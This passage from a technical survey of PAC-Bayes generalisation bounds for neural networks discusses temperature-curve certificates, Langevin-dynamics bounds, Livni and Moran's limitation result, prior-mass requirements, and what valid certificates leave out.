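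Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use this identity to address the well-known puzzle that a large network can fit random labels almost as well as true ones. The network's final training error therefore does not show whether it will generalise, but its error at high temperatures can.

Suppose that, with 10,000 examples and two classes, the average training error stays at 0.5 until γ = 1,000 for true labels and γ = 20,000 for random labels, then drops to zero. At λ = 50,000 both posteriors fit the data perfectly, but the areas under their training-error curves are 500 nats for true labels and 10,000 for random labels, which give binary-KL certificates of 0.05 and 0.63. The cruder bound K ≤ λ ∫ r_n dπ from the section on temperature replaces each area with a rectangle of 25,000 nats, which gives a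 certificate of 0.92 for both.

A posterior that fits random binary labels must have a large KL divergence from the prior. Every classifier has a true risk of 1/2 on such labels, so a valid risk bound must be at least 1/2. Since kl(0, 1/2) = log 2, a posterior that fits 10,000 random labels perfectly has a divergence of at least about 6,900 nats, except on the rare training sets where the bound fails.

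### Measuring the area in practice

Maurer and colleagues tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units, using 8,000 training examples. They sampled weights by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step, at inverse temperatures λ from 0 to 64,000. With true labels on two-class MNIST, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at λ = 500 and 0.1 at λ = 1,000. With random labels, it was still about 0.1 at λ = 64,000. CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles were harder to classify, so the training error with true labels fell more slowly at first, and the certificates were looser.

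Multiplying the width of each temperature interval by the average loss at its left end, then adding the products, overestimates the area under the loss curve if the samples are exact, because the curve never rises. But SGLD samples only approximately, and the available guarantees allow a large error. If the loss lies in [0, 1] and each sampled distribution is within 0.01 nats of the correct one, the error in the area at λ = 64,000 could be as large as 4,500 nats, which is more than half a nat per training example. Even under favourable assumptions about unknown constants, the available theory would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ to tell one temperature from twice that temperature, and training with steps that small is impractical.

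Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the estimate. They train the same network on the same inputs with random labels, for which the risk is known to be 1/2, and find the factor by which they must multiply the area to bring the certificate up to that value. They then multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor, which was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10. The method assumes that sampling errors distort both areas in the same proportion.

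The calibrated figures are not rigorous certificates, which would need an upper bound on the true divergence. For random labels, the PAC-Bayes theorem implies only that this divergence is at least the calibrated area. Maurer and colleagues get an upper bound by assuming that the theorem is tight. They also support the proportionality assumption with an argument for Bayesian linear regression at very low temperatures, where the label-independent part of the divergence dominates and both ratios therefore approach 1. This is weak support for networks, where the method is useful because the two areas differ.

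The calibrated bounds were above the test error in every case tried, and often close to it. The ten-class MNIST comparison uses the full training set and priors that do not depend on the data.

| Network | Method | Test error | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, best certificate | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Maurer and colleagues, calibrated | 0.034 | 0.247 |
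| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, best certificate | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Maurer and colleagues, calibrated | 0.018 | 0.203 |

The calibrated numbers are lower and the networks predict better, but only the bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues are certificates. With a training error of 0.012 and 60,000 images, inverting the binary-KL formula for the 0.247 bound gives a calibrated divergence of about 14,000 nats.

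### Bounds that hold throughout training

A sampler may need an impractically long time to reach the Gibbs posterior. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a bound that applies at any chosen moment of training. The weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian prior and then follow continuous Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and added noise. If the weight decay matches the prior, the Gibbs posterior ρ̂_λ is a stationary distribution of this process, so weights drawn from it keep that distribution.

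Let ρ_t be the distribution of the weights at time t. Writing out the densities gives

K(ρ_t, π) = K(ρ_t, ρ̂_λ) − λ ∫ r_n dρ_t − log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ,

K(π, ρ̂_λ) = λ ∫ r_n dπ + log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ.

A general form of the second law of thermodynamics states that the divergence of a Markov process from a stationary distribution never increases. Since the process starts at π, K(ρ_t, ρ̂_λ) is at most K(π, ρ̂_λ). Adding the two equations cancels the logarithms and leaves

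K(ρ_t, π) ≤ λ (∫ r_n dπ − ∫ r_n dρ_t) ≤ λ ∫ r_n dπ.

The gap between risk and training error is then roughly √(λ ∫ r_n dπ/(2n)), regardless of the number of weights or the length of training. Here r_n is the loss used in training, such as the logistic loss, but the bound can be applied to the 0-1 error. If the average initial loss ∫ r_n dπ is 0.69, the gap is about 0.29 at λ = n/4 and 0.59 at λ = n. Several earlier bounds for the same dynamics grew exponentially with λ.

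Harel and colleagues found values of λ of order n that gave informative bounds on a few small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and the SVHN house-number images. The training error plus the gap was below 0.5, but the bounds were not tight. The gap depends only on the initial loss, so the learner can calculate it before training, but it cannot be used to tell true labels from random ones. On random labels, the noise keeps the training error high. At λ = n/4, the training error must stay above about 0.2, because the risk on random labels is 0.5.

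Ordinary training does not satisfy these assumptions exactly. Finite steps change the stationary distribution, and without weight decay or bounded weights there may not be one. The noise may also raise the training error, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower risk. For linear regression, Harel and colleagues show that the noise does little harm when λ is much larger than d, and that the gap vanishes when λ is much smaller than n. Both conditions can hold when there are far more examples (n) than parameters (d).

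Maurer and colleagues sharpen the result by using the fact that the process approaches the Gibbs posterior. If a_t is the fraction of the initial divergence from ρ̂_λ that remains at time t, then

K(ρ_t, π) ≤ a_t λ ∫ r_n dπ + (1 − a_t) ∫_0^λ e(γ) dγ.

As a_t falls from 1 to 0, the bound changes from the area of the rectangle to the area under the curve. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) extends Harel and colleagues' argument to Rényi divergences and uses it to control other properties of noisy training.

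### A learnable problem without a useful bound

Some easy problems have no useful PAC-Bayes bound. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) describes one in which the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the correct label is −1 up to some unknown threshold and +1 above it. Any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the examples needs fewer than 50 of them to reach an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large N is.

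Livni and Moran prove that for every learning algorithm with a fixed sample size m, and for N large enough, there is a noise-free distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's risk exceeds 1/4 or its posterior is further from the prior than any limit set in advance. This holds for every prior, including one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The proof first uses Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in large structures, to show that the inputs contain a large subset on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples, not their values. The hard distribution is uniform on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. An algorithm that learns must switch from mostly predicting −1 to mostly predicting +1, so its probability of predicting +1 must jump by about 1/m or more at one of the training inputs.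 If that input moves anywhere between its neighbours, the order is unchanged and the jump moves with it. Each position gives a different posterior, and no single prior can be close to most of them. The divergence therefore grows without limit as the number of positions grows.

For example, suppose the inputs are uniform and the learner always puts the threshold at the largest input labelled −1. With 50 examples, the expected risk is about 0.02. Under the best possible prior, the average divergence is about 11 nats for N = 10⁶ and 227 nats for N = 10¹⁰⁰. The binary-KL risk bounds at these divergences are 0.28 and 0.99.

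This rule could easily be changed to avoid the problem, and the theorem that covers all algorithms is much weaker at realistic sizes. Its lower bound involves taking the logarithm of N once for each example. Taking the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰ five times gives a negative number, so the theorem gives no restriction for five examples and N = 10¹⁰⁰. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

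They also point out that the difficulty disappears if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. The learner can then choose from 100 thresholds spaced at equal probabilities, one of which errs on at most 1% of inputs. Under a uniform prior over these thresholds, the divergence is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, for every N. In practice, the learner could estimate the thresholds' positions from unlabelled inputs. The earlier bound for linear classifiers does not contradict the theorem, because it relies on the assumption that a small rotation of a classifier changes few predictions.

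According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers raised another objection, that the paper used a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest. The authors answered that even Seeger's binary-KL bound can fail. Their answer is sound, because the theorem makes the divergence itself arbitrarily large, and Seeger's bound then approaches 1 too.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) generalised the result, showing that if a class has a learning rule with suitably small divergence for every distribution, its Littlestone dimension must be finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best online learner, and it is infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers. The limitation applies to guarantees for all distributions at once, so it does not rule out a good certificate on a particular dataset.

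### How much prior mass good predictors need

Picard-Weibel and colleagues study which priors allow a good certificate, and prove that the best achievable value of most PAC-Bayes bounds depends only on the distribution of training errors under the prior. For Catoni's bound this is clear from the free energy −(1/λ) log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ, which depends on the predictors only through their training errors r_n. The number of weights has no separate effect, which may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not see the divergence grow with network size.

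A good certificate therefore needs enough prior mass on predictors with low training error. Let p be the prior mass of predictors with training error below r. All the others have error at least r, so ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ is at most p + exp(−λr). For a certificate of at most G, Catoni's bound then requires

p + exp(−λr) ≥ (1/ε) exp(λ²/(8n) − λG).

The right side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/ε. For n = 60,000, G = 0.015 and ε = 0.035, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues confirm numerically that the prior needs roughly this much mass on predictors with a training error below 1%.

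The required prior mass is tiny but still hard to achieve. A predictor that guesses each of the 60,000 MNIST labels independently has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of an error under 1.65%. Even a prior that groups the images into 20 pure clusters, two per digit, and labels the clusters at random puts a mass of only about 10⁻²⁰ on predictors with an error that low.

Much of this prior-mass requirement comes from the Hoeffding step in Catoni's bound. Suppose the prior groups the images into 100 pure clusters and labels them at random. The perfect labelling then has a prior mass of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far too little for Catoni's bound to give a certificate of 1.5%. A posterior concentrated on that labelling has a divergence of 230 nats from the prior, which gives a certificate of 0.4% with the binary-KL bound and 4.4% with the Hoeffding version. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds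 would need less prior mass, but they had not determined how much.

Their broader criticism also applies to the binary-KL bound, because its best value also depends only on the training errors under the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound can show that a network generalises because the prior favours networks that fit the data, but it does not explain why the prior favours them. The temperature curve measures this preference, because e(γ) depends only on the distribution of r_n under π. As a rough guide, a divergence of 14,000 nats corresponds to a prior mass of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but far larger than random guessing would give. If the calibration is approximately right, a plain Gaussian over weights already favours functions that fit handwritten digits, and explaining this requires a theory of network architecture and data.

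Picard-Weibel and colleagues are also sceptical of priors trained on part of the data. In 14 published cases, they compared the PAC-Bayes certificate with an ordinary test bound for the network at the prior's centre, computed on the data not used to train the prior. The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases.

| Case | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
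| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of data for the prior | 0.1667 | 0.1560 |
| Electricity | 0.223 | 0.229 |

In such cases the network has done most of its learning before the PAC-Bayes step, and the small prior variance keeps the posterior close to that network. The certificates are valid but add little to a held-out test. A bound whose prior uses no data is more informative about why learning works. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give the example of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds, which use a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. These bounds are tight, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute this to the idea of compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory.

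### Does reparameterisation make the bound arbitrary?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* raises a related objection. Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the bound on the gap does not inherently favor simple predictors over strange ones.

The paper gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where the learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these data, but at x = 0 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of 361 linear functions, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that all start with x³ − 4x². Under a uniform prior on its own class, each function has a divergence of log 361, or 5.9 nats, so PAC-Bayes gives them the same certificate.

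The certificate also includes the training error, so more data can make the certificates for the two priors differ. If the true function is f(x) = x, every cubic in the second class matches it on at most three of the 19 inputs. With enough examples spread over all inputs, the second prior gives a high training error and therefore a poor certificate, even though its bound on the gap is just as small. Transforming the labels along with the predictors would leave the learning problem the same up to relabeling, so the bound should not change.

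This answers the objection that the certificate is arbitrary, but it does not justify any particular prior. No theorem guarantees in advance that a given prior will suit the next problem. The paper agrees with Picard-Weibel and colleagues on this point. It argues that the preference for one prior over another must come from outside the data, and proposes favouring short programs that can use any information already available.

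Merging parameters that define the same predictor can reduce the divergence. *PAC–Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) proves that this merging leaves the empirical and population risks unchanged and splits the divergence into two non-negative parts. One part compares the posterior and prior over distinct predictors, and the other compares how they spread mass among equivalent parameters. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) gives an exact decomposition for any measurable description of a network's behaviour.

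For the Gibbs posterior the second part is zero, because its density relative to the prior depends on θ only through the training error, which is the same for equivalent parameters. For a Gaussian approximation the second part can be positive, for example because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks that Rouchouse and colleagues study. Bounds for variational networks may therefore be loose for a reason unrelated to the predictors.

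### What a valid certificate leaves out

All these guarantees assume that the training data and new examples are sampled independently from the same distribution, which *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls the key assumption. If the distribution changes, the expected loss, for losses in [0, 1], can rise by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The training data contain no information about this distance, so a certificate of 0.02 for photographs from one hospital does not by itself bound the risk for photographs from another.

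Most certificates cover a network with randomly drawn weights, but users normally deploy a single fixed network, often the one at the posterior's mean. For linear classifiers and a Gaussian posterior, the classifier at the mean is the majority vote, and its risk is at most twice the integrated risk. No such relation holds in general for deep networks. A single-draw bound covers one random draw from the posterior but not the mean. An ordinary test bound applies to any fixed network chosen without the test data.

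Finally, a bound on the average error does not show that the network's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose a classifier reports 99.9% confidence on every input but errs on 2% of them. A risk certificate of 0.03 can be valid for this classifier, even though it errs 20 times as often as its stated confidence implies. The bound also does not apply to each group of users separately. If a group makes up a tenth of the data, its risk can be 0.20 when the overall risk is 0.02.
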